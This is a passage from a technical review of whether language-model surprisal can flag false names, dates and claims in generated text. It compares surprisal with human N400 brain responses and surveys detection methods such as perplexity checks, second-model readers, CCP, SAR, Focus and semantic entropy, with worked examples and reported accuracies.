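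Surprisal and the N400 also differed in places. Readers' responses to words like "incorrect" were almost as small as their responses to "wrong", and smaller than GPT-3's surprisal predicted. The two measures differ more when roles are reversed. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which the N400 to "eat" did not differ significantly between "For breakfast the boys would only eat" and "For breakfast the eggs would only eat". In another, the response to "menu" was no larger after "John left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the" than after a version in which John had just entered. The N400 doesn't reveal these errors, and it might not reveal the one in "Plato taught Socrates" either.

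Surprisal may detect such errors better than the N400 does. In a similar test, older neural language models gave "devouring" a higher surprisal in "The hearty meal was devouring" than in "The hungry boy was devouring", though readers' N400s did not differ. Severe anomalies and reversed roles tend to produce a later positive voltage, often called the P600. In *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models*, a 2025 comparison of brain recordings with a speech model, Qwen2-Audio, surprisal predicted the brain's response between 300 and 600 milliseconds but not between 600 and 1,000. Surprisal therefore matches the N400 best, and some of the brain's reaction to a faulty sentence comes later.

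In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) recommend this kind of comparison generally. An experimenter who wants to show that readers use knowledge of the physical world might compare "When the steel ball smashed into the glass vase, the vase broke" with a version in which the ball broke. The first version is more plausible, but it is also more predictable from the way people write. Trott and colleagues advise fitting one statistical model with surprisal alone and another with both surprisal and the experimental condition. If the second fits reliably better, predictability as the language model measures it can't fully explain the effect.

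The same method would suit the experiments on truth, with "true or false" as the condition. A larger N400 to "white" than to "yellow" would be evidence of a response to truth itself only if the difference remained after controlling for surprisal. Trott and colleagues also caution that a correlation with surprisal doesn't establish that prediction causes the brain response, and they see no evidence that predictability fully explains how people process language.

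### From readers to models

In plain affirmative sentences about familiar facts, the true word is usually the expected one, so a measure of expectation will look like a measure of truth, as it did with the Dutch trains. But a true word is unexpected when the sentence is pointless to say, or when it has so many true endings that none is likely. The experiments don't establish that readers ignore truth. In Nieuwland and Kuperberg's natural sentences, the N400 followed truth even under negation, though the true word in those sentences was also a reasonable one to expect.

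For a checker, "familiar" is the more troublesome condition. A model that has learned the relevant facts well would seldom write "white", or name "Brasília" as the capital of Malta. Its false claims will more often concern facts it has learned less well, and the experiments on human readers provide little evidence about less familiar facts. Martin and colleagues set such cases apart, and Haase and colleagues chose people whom their readers would probably recognise.

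The N400 measures how people process sentences that experimenters wrote, while an overseer deals with errors that a model made. One can object that the N400 therefore has no bearing on this question, and much of this objection is right. The experiments can't show how often a model's errors are surprising, or whether its false names have higher surprisal than its true ones. The case of "devouring" also shows that a failure of the N400 doesn't imply a failure of surprisal. Even a close match between the N400 and surprisal would only mean that the model's expectations resemble those of readers.

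People rated "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" as clearly true, yet other readers' brains responded to its last word as strongly as to a word that made a sentence false. A reader can thus know that a sentence is true and still find it unexpected. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is, so a true word can also have high surprisal, even if the model has learned the fact. Finding that false words have higher surprisal in affirmative sentences about well-known facts therefore can't show, on its own, whether surprisal would still identify false words when the true word isn't the expected one.

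## Surprisal on text the model reads

In *Towards Few-Shot Fact-Checking via Perplexity*, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2's perplexity to check claims. The true sentence "Washing hands prevents the spread of diseases" had a perplexity of 97, or an average surprisal of 6.6 bits per token. Replacing "prevents" with "helps" made the sentence false and raised its perplexity to 201, or 7.7 bits per token. To check a claim, they put a passage of evidence before it, measured the perplexity of the claim's tokens only, and called the claim unsupported if the perplexity exceeded a threshold. They set the threshold using two to 50 labelled examples.

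Much of the accuracy came from the evidence. On claims adapted from Wikipedia, half of which were supported, the largest GPT-2 was right 73.7% of the time with the evidence and 56.7% without it. On scientific claims about Covid-19, it was right 78.2% of the time with evidence and 73.4% without. But on Covid-19 claims that journalists had checked, it was right 72.8% of the time, less than the 77.4% it would have scored by calling every claim unsupported.

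Lee and colleagues also suggested sorting claims by perplexity so that human fact-checkers see the most surprising ones first. In both Covid-19 sets, more than 80% of the top claims were unsupported at every cutoff they used. A random order would give about 59% for the scientific claims and 77% for the journalists' claims, so the gain for the journalists' claims may be small.

Comparing two versions of the same text is easier, because the wording they share largely cancels out. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, paired recent neuroscience abstracts with altered versions that reported a different result. Choosing the version with the lower perplexity identified the real abstract 81.4% of the time, averaged over the models, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. The models did much worse when they read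 only the sentences that differed, so the background and methods must have helped. A checker normally has just one version, but a program could write the other by reversing the claim.

### Contradiction between two sentences

Shi and colleagues tested whether surprisal rises when one sentence contradicts the one before it. They predicted higher surprisal on the second sentence's content words if the first sentence implied that the second was false. They counted a pair as non-contradictory if the second sentence followed from the first or was merely compatible with it.

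The researchers gave the model the second sentence alone, both sentences in a row, or both joined as "Since [first], therefore [second]". They computed the surprisal of each content word, correcting for words made of several tokens, and took the last word's score, the highest score or the average. They also tried measuring each word against the most probable word at that point, but this made little difference.

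The four models were small, with 3 or 4 billion parameters: Llama-3.2-3B, its post-trained version, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B. The test pairs came from three sources. One set of 1,000 was based on image captions, and another 120 were generated sentences such as "Mary is in the kitchen" and "Mary is in the bedroom". The rest were three sets of 100 pairs about capitals, official languages and software companies, built from the database Wikidata. Half the pairs in each set were contradictions. Shi and colleagues chose a threshold for each model on separate caption pairs and used it for every set. With "since" and "therefore" and the average score, the four models gave these results:

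| Test pairs | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 61.5–64.3% | 0.67–0.70 |
| People and places | 54.2–72.5% | 0.56–0.87 |
| Wikidata facts | 83–100% | 0.98–1.00 |

The models scored well on the Wikidata sets, but there the non-contradictory sentence repeats the first one word for word. A program that only checked whether the two sentences were identical would score 100% without any geographical data. The models also separated true from false capitals well when they read the second sentence alone, although this took a higher threshold. The false capitals were random picks, though, like Brasília for Malta, and a plausible error like Sydney for Australia would be a harder test.

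Surprisal is a weak signal of contradiction in the caption pairs, which are closer to ordinary text. In a sample with a more natural mix, 31% of the pairs were contradictions. Always answering "no contradiction" would be right about 69% of the time, compared with about 71% when judging by Qwen's surprisal.

Averaging the word scores worked better than using only the last word's score on captions, but the last word's score worked better on the sentences about people and places, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.92, presumably because the last word names the place. This suggests that surprisal works better when the checker already knows which word to examine. Shi and colleagues write in their online abstract that surprisal "can localize" inconsistency, but in the paper they claim only an association and leave finding the responsible words to future work.

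Some of the errors are basic. After "John is in the bedroom. John is in the", Llama gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal of the candidates. Yet the same model answered correctly when asked outright whether the two sentences contradicted each other. So low surprisal on a contradiction doesn't show that the model can't detect it.

### After a false premise

The Malta example shows how much surprisal depends on the preceding text:

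| Text before the sentence | Capital named | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Brasília (false) | 18.1 |
| None | Valletta (true) | 0.16 |
| "The capital of Malta is Brasília." | Valletta (true) | 2.5 |
| "Since the capital of Malta is Brasília, therefore" | Valletta (true) | 12.8 |

Valletta is the capital in every row, but its surprisal rises from 0.16 to 12.8. When only the false sentence comes first, the next sentence might still correct it. Adding "Therefore" makes a correction much less likely.

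Shi and colleagues then swapped the sentences in all the pairs about capitals, so that in each contradiction the first sentence was false and the second true. Accuracy fell for all three presentations, but least for "since" and "therefore". However, a model succeeds on this test by giving a true sentence high surprisal, which someone checking for factual errors would count as a false alarm.

The same could happen in a long document. If a report gives the wrong founding year in its introduction, the right year may have higher surprisal when it appears in the conclusion, while a repetition of the wrong year will probably have low surprisal. Scoring each claim separately avoids this but also removes context that can help, as it did with the neuroscience abstracts.

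An error might even make other errors less surprising. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as they would be if falsehoods were scattered at random. A model trained on such text could therefore predict it better by treating one falsehood as a sign of more. This evidence is indirect because such labels usually record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so a strike accurately reported as called off would be labelled "false".

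### Fit with a source and fit with the world

Checking whether a claim agrees with a given text is different from checking whether it is true. Agreement may matter more for a summary, and truth for a biography. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how often the two checks give different answers. In one example, a news article mentions "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". His title and first name are correct, but neither is in the article.

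A set of 800 summaries written by the model BART contained 2,838 labelled entities. The source articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were true but not in the articles, 421 were neither in the articles nor confirmed by a search, and the other 55 misused something the articles contained. About half of the entities missing from the articles were therefore true, so a checker who flagged all of them would raise about one false alarm for each real error.

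Cao and colleagues computed two probabilities for each entity to tell true additions from false ones. One model saw only the rest of the summary, and another also saw the article. If the article makes an entity much more probable, the article probably supports it. If the entity was probable even without the article, the model may have learned it in training. An entity that is improbable with or without the article is suspect. A classifier then compared each entity with labelled examples, using the two probabilities and whether the entity appeared in the article.

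The classifier judged whether an entity was true with 91.0% accuracy, against 81.3% for checking whether its words appeared in the article. The two methods were almost equal at judging whether the article supported the entity, at 93.1% and 92.9%. The probabilities therefore helped mainly in judging truth. They would not help with a popular misconception, because it could be probable without the article and still be false.

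Yamada and Arase (2026), in *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, check only whether an answer fits its source. Their program hides one word of the answer at a time, and a small model reads the source and the rest of the answer. The program compares the model's internal representation of the gap with that of each token in the source. If even the closest match is too weak, the program flags the hidden word as unsupported. Otherwise, the match shows the user where to look in the source. Yamada and Arase trained the model on human-marked examples to give supported words strong matches and unsupported ones weak matches. The score is a similarity, not a probability, so it isn't strictly surprisal, but it relies on the same idea that a supported word should be predictable from the source.

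The method was tested on text from six language models. In answers to questions, it found 83% of the text that people had marked as hallucinated, and 41% of what it flagged was hallucinated. In news summaries, it found only 38% of the hallucinated text, and 43% of what it flagged was hallucinated. The share it found varied more with the kind of error than with the kind of text. For statements with no basis in the source, it found 76% of the evident cases and 83% of the subtle ones, but for statements that contradicted the source, it found only 16% and 18%.

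In one example, a pharmacists' association opposed certain laws according to the source but "urged" them according to the answer. The program matched "urged" to "oppose" with high confidence and accepted it. A contradiction is usually about something the source discusses, so the wrong word has a close match there. The near-perfect scores of Shi and colleagues are consistent with this, because they came from pairs in which the right word was an exact copy and the wrong one was new.

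### Sentences with "not"

Human readers' brains can respond more strongly to a true negated sentence than to a false one, and language models show a similar pattern. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it. It was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish. False statements in these sets therefore tended to be less surprising than true ones, so checking the most surprising statements first would do worse than checking in random order.

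The models do respond to "not", but often too weakly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "An animal that can fly is a" and the same sentence with "cannot". The models scored the right word higher than the wrong one 92% to 97% of the time without negation, but only 45% to 58% of the time with it. Adding the negation still shifted the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of the pairs.

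Both can be true if, for example, "bird" is 16 times as probable as "dog" after "can fly" but only twice as probable after "cannot fly". The gap in surprisal then shrinks from 4 bits to 1, but "bird" is still less surprising. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the models' later layers, which makes words associated with the topic more probable. Disabling that attention raised accuracy on the negated sentences to between 64% and 69%.

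Negation also caused errors in both methods that score claims against a text. When Lee and colleagues added a negated copy of each scientific claim about Covid-19, the accuracy of their smallest GPT-2 model fell from 66.8% to 53.0%. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Llama gave "kitchen" the third-lowest surprisal in "John is in the kitchen" even after reading that John was *not* in the kitchen.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) describes 2023 experiments in which larger models were no more sensitive to negation than smaller ones, or even less sensitive, unless they had been through instruction training. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested eight newer models with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Models that had answered the ordinary question correctly often gave the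 same answer to the negated one. This happened in about 52% of cases for GPT-5.6 Luna, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5, and between 37% and 71% across all eight models. The open models repeated their original answer more often when they had given it with higher confidence.

These questions are odd, and a model might reasonably treat "not" as a mistake, so the figures may overstate the problem in ordinary prose. The figures also come from written answers, not surprisal. Still, a checker comparing a claim with a reversed version would do better to replace a word, as with "prevents" and "helps", than to insert "not".

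### A second model as reader

When a model writes a confident error, its own surprisal is low by definition. A second model may have learned the fact correctly, or may at least make different mistakes. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) give the example of a model that confidently dates the United States' entry into the Second World War to 1942 instead of 1941. A second model reads the answer and gives "1942" a low probability.

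One study tested pairs of small models, using the second model's perplexity to separate wrong answers from right ones. On a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. The first model's entropy was slightly better on trivia questions without a supporting passage (0.78 against 0.75), and the second model's perplexity was slightly better on school arithmetic (0.62 against 0.58).

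Another check is to have the second model answer the question itself and see whether the two answers agree. Among pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate, checking agreement gave an AUROC of 0.90 on arithmetic, while the second model's perplexity gave 0.62. On the exam the two methods were nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.75. The main advantage of using surprisal here is that reading an answer usually takes less compute than writing one.

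*Ask a Local* (Creo, Cerezo-Costas and colleagues, 2025) compares several readers instead of relying on one. In its example, someone tells a room of people from different countries, "The last king of the Habsburg dynasty was Philip II of Spain". Most might accept this, but a Spaniard may remember that it was Charles II.

In their method, the readers are mostly small models, each trained on one language. Every reader processes the question and the answer, and a program records each word's perplexity, rescaled so that the models are comparable. An assistant model estimates how relevant each reader is to the question. The program then calculates a "local" perplexity, which gives more weight to the relevant readers, and a "foreign" one, which gives more weight to the others. A word's final score depends about equally on how much these two differ and on the average perplexity across all readers.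 The program selects words that score above the answer's average, and the assistant model expands each into a phrase.

In the Habsburg example, the correct name "Charles" also has a high perplexity, so a check that uses only one model might flag it. But the Spanish model's perplexity is much higher than the other models' only for "Philip", so comparing the models can avoid flagging a correct name that is merely unusual.

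The results were weaker than the example suggests. Creo and colleagues tested the method on answers in 14 languages and measured its overlap with human annotations, meaning the text that both marked divided by the text that either marked. The overlap was typically about 0.3, which is about what marking every word as false gives, and ranged from 0.13 for Mandarin to 0.42 for Italian. The scores contained some information, since their correlation with the annotations was between 0.11 and 0.42, while marking every word gives zero. On the same shared task, the system in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) looked up external information and reached an average overlap of 0.53.

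### Truths the reader does not know

A second model also gives high surprisal to correct statements that it has not learned. Suppose an answer correctly names the mayor of a small town, and the second model spreads its probability evenly over 64 names, including the correct one. The correct name then has a surprisal of 6 bits, and so does each of the 63 wrong ones. The entropy is also 6 bits, so a checker can at least tell that the model has no firm expectation.

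An outdated reader is harder to detect. If it assigns the previous mayor a probability of 99% and spreads the other 1% evenly over 64 names, the correct name has a surprisal of 12.6 bits, while the entropy is only 0.14 bits. A checker would see the same pattern if the reader were right and the text contained a confident error. The checker would need another source to tell the two cases apart. Gorbett and Jana point out that surprisal can also be high when the reader assigns a low probability to the wording of a correct answer.

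The best choice of reader depends on the task. On the multiple-choice exam, Gorbett and Jana found that models of similar size from different families could check each other well. On trivia with a supporting passage, readers did better when they were much more accurate than the writer. One pair with almost equal accuracy had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the writer's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 on the same answers.

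A model may need less knowledge of its own to check a text if it can also read the source. In *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026) had small models read finished text and combined the models' entropy with measures of their internal activity, including attention to the source. The largest of the seven models was eighteen times the size of the smallest, but their AUROCs were within 2.3 percentage points of each other. On the collection of answers and summaries that Yamada and Arase also used, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 8 billion.

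Without a source, a reader model weaker than the writer is at a disadvantage. Obeso and colleagues applied probes trained on one model to text from others, and all the probes did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that larger models state correct facts that the smaller ones lack the knowledge to verify. Missing knowledge should affect surprisal as well as probes. Gorbett and Jana tested only readers at least as accurate as the writer, and someone overseeing the most capable model available may have no such reader.

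## Surprising words that contain no error

A correct statement can have high surprisal because the model hasn't learned the fact, but also because the fact could be worded in other, equally good ways. A model may have learned a fact well and still give a low probability to the wording used. A checker who follows surprisal will then spend time on statements that didn't need checking.

### Where false alarms come from

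Synonyms are the simplest reason a correct word can be surprising. If a model splits all its probability evenly between "computer" and "PC", either word has a surprisal of 1 bit, even though both state the same fact. With eight equally likely synonyms, each would have 3 bits. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) use the same pair in *Surface Form Competition* to explain a problem with multiple-choice tests that take the most probable option as the model's answer. A correct option can lose to a wrong one because synonyms that aren't listed take part of its probability.

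*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the probability each answer loses to synonyms by adding up the probabilities of all its wordings and subtracting that of the listed one. This loss can't change which answer ranks first as long as the total probability of everything off the list is less than the gap between the top two answers. A checker who ranks separate claims by surprisal has no such guarantee, since any probability a claim loses to a synonym raises its surprisal and can move it up the ranking.

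A word can also be surprising because the model could have mentioned a different fact. After naming a chemist's birthplace, a biography could move on to her parents, her schooling, her marriage or her first job. If the four are equally likely, the word that settles the topic has 2 bits of surprisal, although all four sentences might be true. Similarly, if an actor has made 32 films, the sentence "She appeared in" has 32 true endings. If they are equally likely, the title has 5 bits of surprisal.

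Many of these choices fall at the start of a sentence, where errors are rare. In the ChatGPT biographies that Yeh and colleagues studied, the hallucination rate was 9% for the first six words of a sentence and 36% for the last six. Surprisal was instead higher near the start, with more false alarms there and more missed errors near the end. In a sentence about the footballer Fernandinho, the opening words "Fernandinho began" had higher surprisal than "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" at the end, where the errors were.

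Rare names can cause false alarms. Yeh and colleagues report that Focus, one of the scores they tested (explained below), marked the film title "A Bronx Tale" as doubtful in a text that mentioned it correctly. They attribute this to the surprisal and entropy that Focus starts from. *False Positives in Entity-Level Hallucination Detection*, a forum post about five such scores, describes the same problem with correct technical terms and multi-token names. It suggests that some correct phrases score badly because they seldom appear in training data.

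An unusual style has a similar effect. If a history says that a bridge "gave up the ghost" in 1940, most of the phrase's surprisal comes from "gave", because "collapsed" is a likelier verb. "Ghost" is almost certain after "gave up the". The figure of speech could easily have higher surprisal than the date, even though the date is more likely to be wrong.

### When a word's score includes another word

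Some false alarms come from the way programs calculate surprisal. Models such as GPT-2 and Llama mark the beginning of a word, usually with a space at the front of its first token, but not the end. GPT-2 splits "matron" into two tokens, " mat" and "ron", so the probability of " mat" covers both the word "mat" and every longer word that begins with that token.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, point out two problems with tokens that begin with a space. If a program multiplies the token probabilities to get a word's probability, "matron" can never be more probable than "mat", even after "I was a". Surprisal caused by one word can also be assigned to the next. After "I was a mat", the model gives much of the probability to "ron", so the next word, "in", gets a high surprisal although nothing is wrong with it.

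Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derive a correction, which Oh and Schuler found independently:

P(word | context) = P(its tokens | context) × P(a new word begins | context and word) / P(a new word begins | context)

The end of the text also counts as a new word here. The factor in the numerator removes longer words, such as "matron", from the score of "mat". The factor in the denominator makes the same correction for the previous word.

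Suppose " mat" has a probability of 1/64 after "I was a". After " mat", "ron" has 15/16, and the other 1/16 goes to new words, half of it to "in". Assume too that a new word is certain to follow "a", "matron" and "in". The surprisals in bits are then:

| Word | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| matron | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| mat | 6 | 10 |
| in (after "mat") | 5 | 1 |

The surprisals of "mat" and "in" total 11 bits with or without the correction. The correction therefore makes little difference to a score that adds surprisal over a whole claim, but it makes a large difference to a score used to find the responsible word.

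The correction has made little difference in reading-time studies. Pimentel and Meister found that corrected surprisal predicted reading times slightly better, while Oh and Schuler found that it predicted them slightly worse. Oh and Schuler attribute this discrepancy to differences in the statistical models. In both studies, surprisal from larger language models still predicted reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. Oh and Schuler expect the correction to matter most where the language model assigns punctuation a high probability, such as at the end of a clause.

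The formula only scores a word it is given, so it can't list the other words the model might have written. Shi and colleagues extended it in 2026 with a search that builds words token by token and keeps the most probable partial words. At each step, the search uses the total probability of starting a new word as the probability that the current word ends. In their version, "mat" has a surprisal of 15.4 and "matron" 13.8, so the more sensible word is now less surprising.

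### A true sentence that ranks above a false one

Even with correct word probabilities, the other causes of false alarms remain. Suppose a model writes two sentences about a sculptor. "She hails from Oslo" is true. "She died in 1998" is false, because she died in 1996. The probabilities are invented:

| Word | Its probability | Where the rest of the probability lay | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
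| She | 1/4 | "Her" 1/2, "The" 1/4 | 2 |
| hails | 1/16 | "won" 1/2, "comes" 7/16 | 4 |
| from | 1 | | 0 |
| Oslo | 7/8 | "Bergen" 1/8 | 0.2 |
| She | 1/2 | "Her" 1/2 | 1 |
| died | 1/2 | "exhibited" 1/2 | 1 |
| in | 1 | | 0 |
| 1998 | 1/2 | "1996" 1/4, "1997" 1/4 | 1 |

The true sentence has a higher total surprisal than the false one (6.2 bits against 3), a higher average (1.5 against 0.75) and a higher maximum (4 against 1), so a checker would start with it whichever measure they used. Nearly all of its surprisal comes from the opening word, the quaint verb and the choice to mention her origins before her prizes. The model gave some probability to a conflicting claim only at "Oslo" and "1998".

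### Counting only the contradictions

Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP), the score that Fadeeva and colleagues recommend, turns the substitution test described earlier into a formula:

CCP(word) = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradiction))

P(same meaning) is the probability of the word itself plus the probabilities of the alternatives that imply the original. The formula leaves out alternatives that would begin a different claim, so CCP is the probability of the word's meaning, given the kind of claim being made. A claim's score is 1 minus the product of its words' CCPs, so a higher score means more uncertainty.

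In the true sentence, "comes" means the same as "hails", while "won" would begin a different claim, so the calculation leaves "won" out. The CCP of "hails" is (1/16 + 7/16) / (1/16 + 7/16) = 1, so its 4 bits of surprisal don't affect the score. "She" and "from" also get 1, as all function words do. "Oslo" gets 7/8 because "Bergen" would contradict it, and the sentence scores 1 − 7/8 = 0.125.

In the false sentence, "died" gets 1 because "exhibited" would begin a different claim. "1998" gets 1/2 because the other two years contradict it, so the sentence scores 0.5. A checker would now start with the false sentence, but it would have scored only 0.02 if the model had given "1998" a probability of 98%.

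The real method examines the ten most probable alternatives at each position. The second model compares them with the original word, using only the earlier words from the same claim as context. When Fadeeva and colleagues gave it the whole sentence up to that point, the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.59 because it classified too many alternatives as having the same meaning as the original.

In the original tests, published in 2024, four models wrote English biographies of 100 famous people, and an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia labelled the claims. CCP's AUROC ranged from 0.58 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.71 for Jais 13b. Multiplying the plain probabilities gave 0.54 and 0.64 for the same two models.

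The automatic labels were only 77% accurate. On 100 claims by the model Vicuna 13b that people checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78, the fact-checker 0.72 and plain probability 0.67. CCP did better than the fact-checker even though the fact-checker could look things up, but 100 claims is a small sample. On Arabic biographies by GPT-4, CCP scored only 0.56, against 0.55 for plain probability.

CCP still raises false alarms. It gave the maximum score of 1.0 to "Heisenberg was appointed as the director of the Max Planck Institute", which is true. It also depends on the second model's judgement. Saying that an actress appeared in one film doesn't contradict saying that she appeared in another, but the second model might mistakenly treat the two statements as contradictory.

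### Weighting words by their effect on the meaning

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* (SAR) keeps ordinary surprisal but weights each token by its relevance, as measured by the deletion test described earlier. A token's relevance is 1 minus the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the text with the token and the text without it. Dividing by the total relevance makes the weights add up to 1:

SAR = Σ weight(token) × surprisal(token)

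In the paper's example, a model answers a question about the ratio of an object's mass to its volume with "density of an object", and "of" has an extremely high surprisal. Suppose "of" has 6 bits and the other three words have 1 bit each. The plain average is then 2.25 bits. If "density" has a weight of 0.85 and each of the other words has 0.05, the weighted average is 1.25 bits (0.85 + 0.3 + 0.05 + 0.05).

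Deleting a word is an imperfect test of its importance. Yeh and colleagues note that removing only "Santa" or only "Cruz" from a text barely changes the similarity score, so both tokens get little weight even though the place name is informative. SAR also has no equivalent of the contradiction test. In the sculptor's biography, deleting "hails" would leave a broken sentence, so the word, which has 4 bits of surprisal, might well keep a high weight.

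SAR's second step compares several sampled answers to the same question. For each answer, it starts with that answer's probability, adds the probabilities of the other answers weighted by their similarity to it, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. An answer therefore gets a lower uncertainty score if the model often generates similar answers.

*Shifting Attention to Relevance* reports average AUROCs for four chat models on trivia and science questions:

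| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average surprisal per token | 0.644 |
| Total surprisal | 0.675 |
| Surprisal weighted by relevance | 0.678 |
| Comparison of answers only | 0.727 |
| Relevance weights and comparison | 0.724 |

The relevance weights did better than a plain average but hardly better than a plain total. Most of the gain came from comparing answers, and adding the weights to that comparison didn't help.

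### Passing doubt forward

*Enhancing Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection with Stronger Focus* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Focus, which makes three changes to ordinary surprisal. One is to score only keywords, which a grammar program picks out, and give every other token zero. This removes false alarms on words like "of".

Next, it adjusts for how common each token is. It multiplies every token's probability by the token's inverse document frequency (IDF), a number that is higher for tokens found in fewer documents, and rescales the results to add up to 1:

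adjusted P(token) = P(token) × IDF(token) / Σ P(v) × IDF(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Suppose that after "She moved to", the model gives "the" a probability of 2/3 and "Oslo" 1/3, and that their IDFs are 1 and 8. The adjusted probability of "Oslo" is (8/3) / (8/3 + 2/3) = 0.8, and its surprisal falls from 1.6 bits to 0.3. A rare name is then less suspicious merely for having been rarer than the alternative.

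The last change passes doubt from earlier words to later ones:

score(keyword) = adjusted surprisal + 2^(adjusted entropy) + 0.9 × inherited doubt

The inherited doubt is an average of the earlier tokens' scores, weighted by the model's attention to each one. The entropy term is roughly the number of options for the next token, so 4 bits of entropy add 16 to the score. A position with many options can therefore score high even if the chosen token had low surprisal.

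Inherited doubt is meant to catch errors that follow from other errors. In the sentence about Fernandinho, Yeh and colleagues found that Focus caught the errors at the end by linking them to an earlier error, "Ukrainian club". But correct names can also inherit doubt, and Focus gave false alarms more often towards the end of sentences. Chen, Chen and colleagues later modelled uncertainty with a graph of the relations within a text, in *Enhancing Uncertainty Modeling with Semantic Graph for Hallucination Detection*.

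The original paper reports that Focus beat earlier methods on every measure used. The published code covers biographies written by GPT-3 and two collections of news summaries, and its example uses a Llama model as the reader.

A more recent comparison, *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), found a much smaller advantage. It scored whole outputs, rather than individual names and dates, on 12 tasks that included translation, summaries and questions. In one set of results, where higher is better, Focus averaged 0.392, perplexity 0.385, plain probability 0.357 and CCP 0.332. On medical questions, Focus scored 0.514 and CCP 0.028, but on one set of news summaries CCP scored 0.407 and Focus 0.276. CCP may score poorly here because it multiplies over every word of an output, while its designers meant it for short claims.

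### Comparing meanings instead of words

Semantic entropy avoids the problem of wording by comparing complete answers. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, have a model answer the same question several times. A second model then groups answers that imply each other in the context of the question. The program adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals:

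semantic entropy = −Σ P(meaning) log P(meaning)

In one example, a model is asked for the capital of France. It answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy of the three answers is 1.36 bits. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the probabilities of the two meanings are 0.9 and 0.1. The entropy of the meanings, called semantic entropy, is only 0.47 bits.

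The remaining 0.89 bits come from the choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris". In general, the entropy of the answers equals the entropy of the meanings plus the average entropy of the wording within each meaning. Semantic entropy is only the entropy of the meanings, so the number of ways to phrase an answer doesn't affect it. It can't detect a false answer that the model gives every time, because the semantic entropy is then zero.

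The grouping removes the effect of wording only to the extent that it is accurate. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand and found the second model's judgements 93% to 96% accurate, but the answers were mostly short. *Shifting Attention to Relevance* reports that about 37% of such judgements were unsatisfactory for sentences averaging more than 20 tokens.

In the original tests, OPT, a base model with 30 billion parameters, answered each question ten times. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a passage. Counting the different meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On the trivia questions, the model gave 3.9 different meanings on average when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. The advantage didn't carry over to the four chat models in the SAR tests, where semantic entropy averaged 0.653 and total surprisal averaged 0.675.

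Later papers have tried to improve the sampling. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) derives semantic entropy from the standard theory of uncertainty in classification and estimates it from answers chosen to differ in meaning. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, presented in 2026, argues that sampling repeatedly from one fixed model misses part of the uncertainty. It adds noise so that the answers also reflect uncertainty about the model itself.

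Semantic entropy doesn't show a checker which word to look at, because it gives one number per question. The sampled answers differ in length and word order, so their tokens can't be compared position by position. In long answers, the model's choice of which facts to mention also becomes a problem again. Ten biographies of the same person could all be true but mention different facts, and so count as ten meanings.

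A checker could turn each claim into a short question, such as "Where does she come from?", but it would then have to sample several new answers for every claim. CCP reuses the probabilities from the original text, and in tests by Fadeeva and colleagues it took only 3% to 8% longer than plain probability.

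## Tests on names, dates and places in generated text

A score that is unaffected by wording can still fail to distinguish false dates from true ones. Testing this requires model-written text in which each name, date and place is labeled true or false. In two 2025 studies with such labels, surprisal identified errors barely better than guessing in one and moderately well in the other.

### Biographies by ChatGPT

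In *Hallu Entity*, the journal version of their preprint, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) explain how they labelled the 157 ChatGPT biographies. They began with FActScore, an existing collection for which GPT-3.5 was asked to write about 183 people, and dropped the 26 cases in which it refused. FActScore splits each biography into statements of a single fact and records whether the person's Wikipedia page supports each one.

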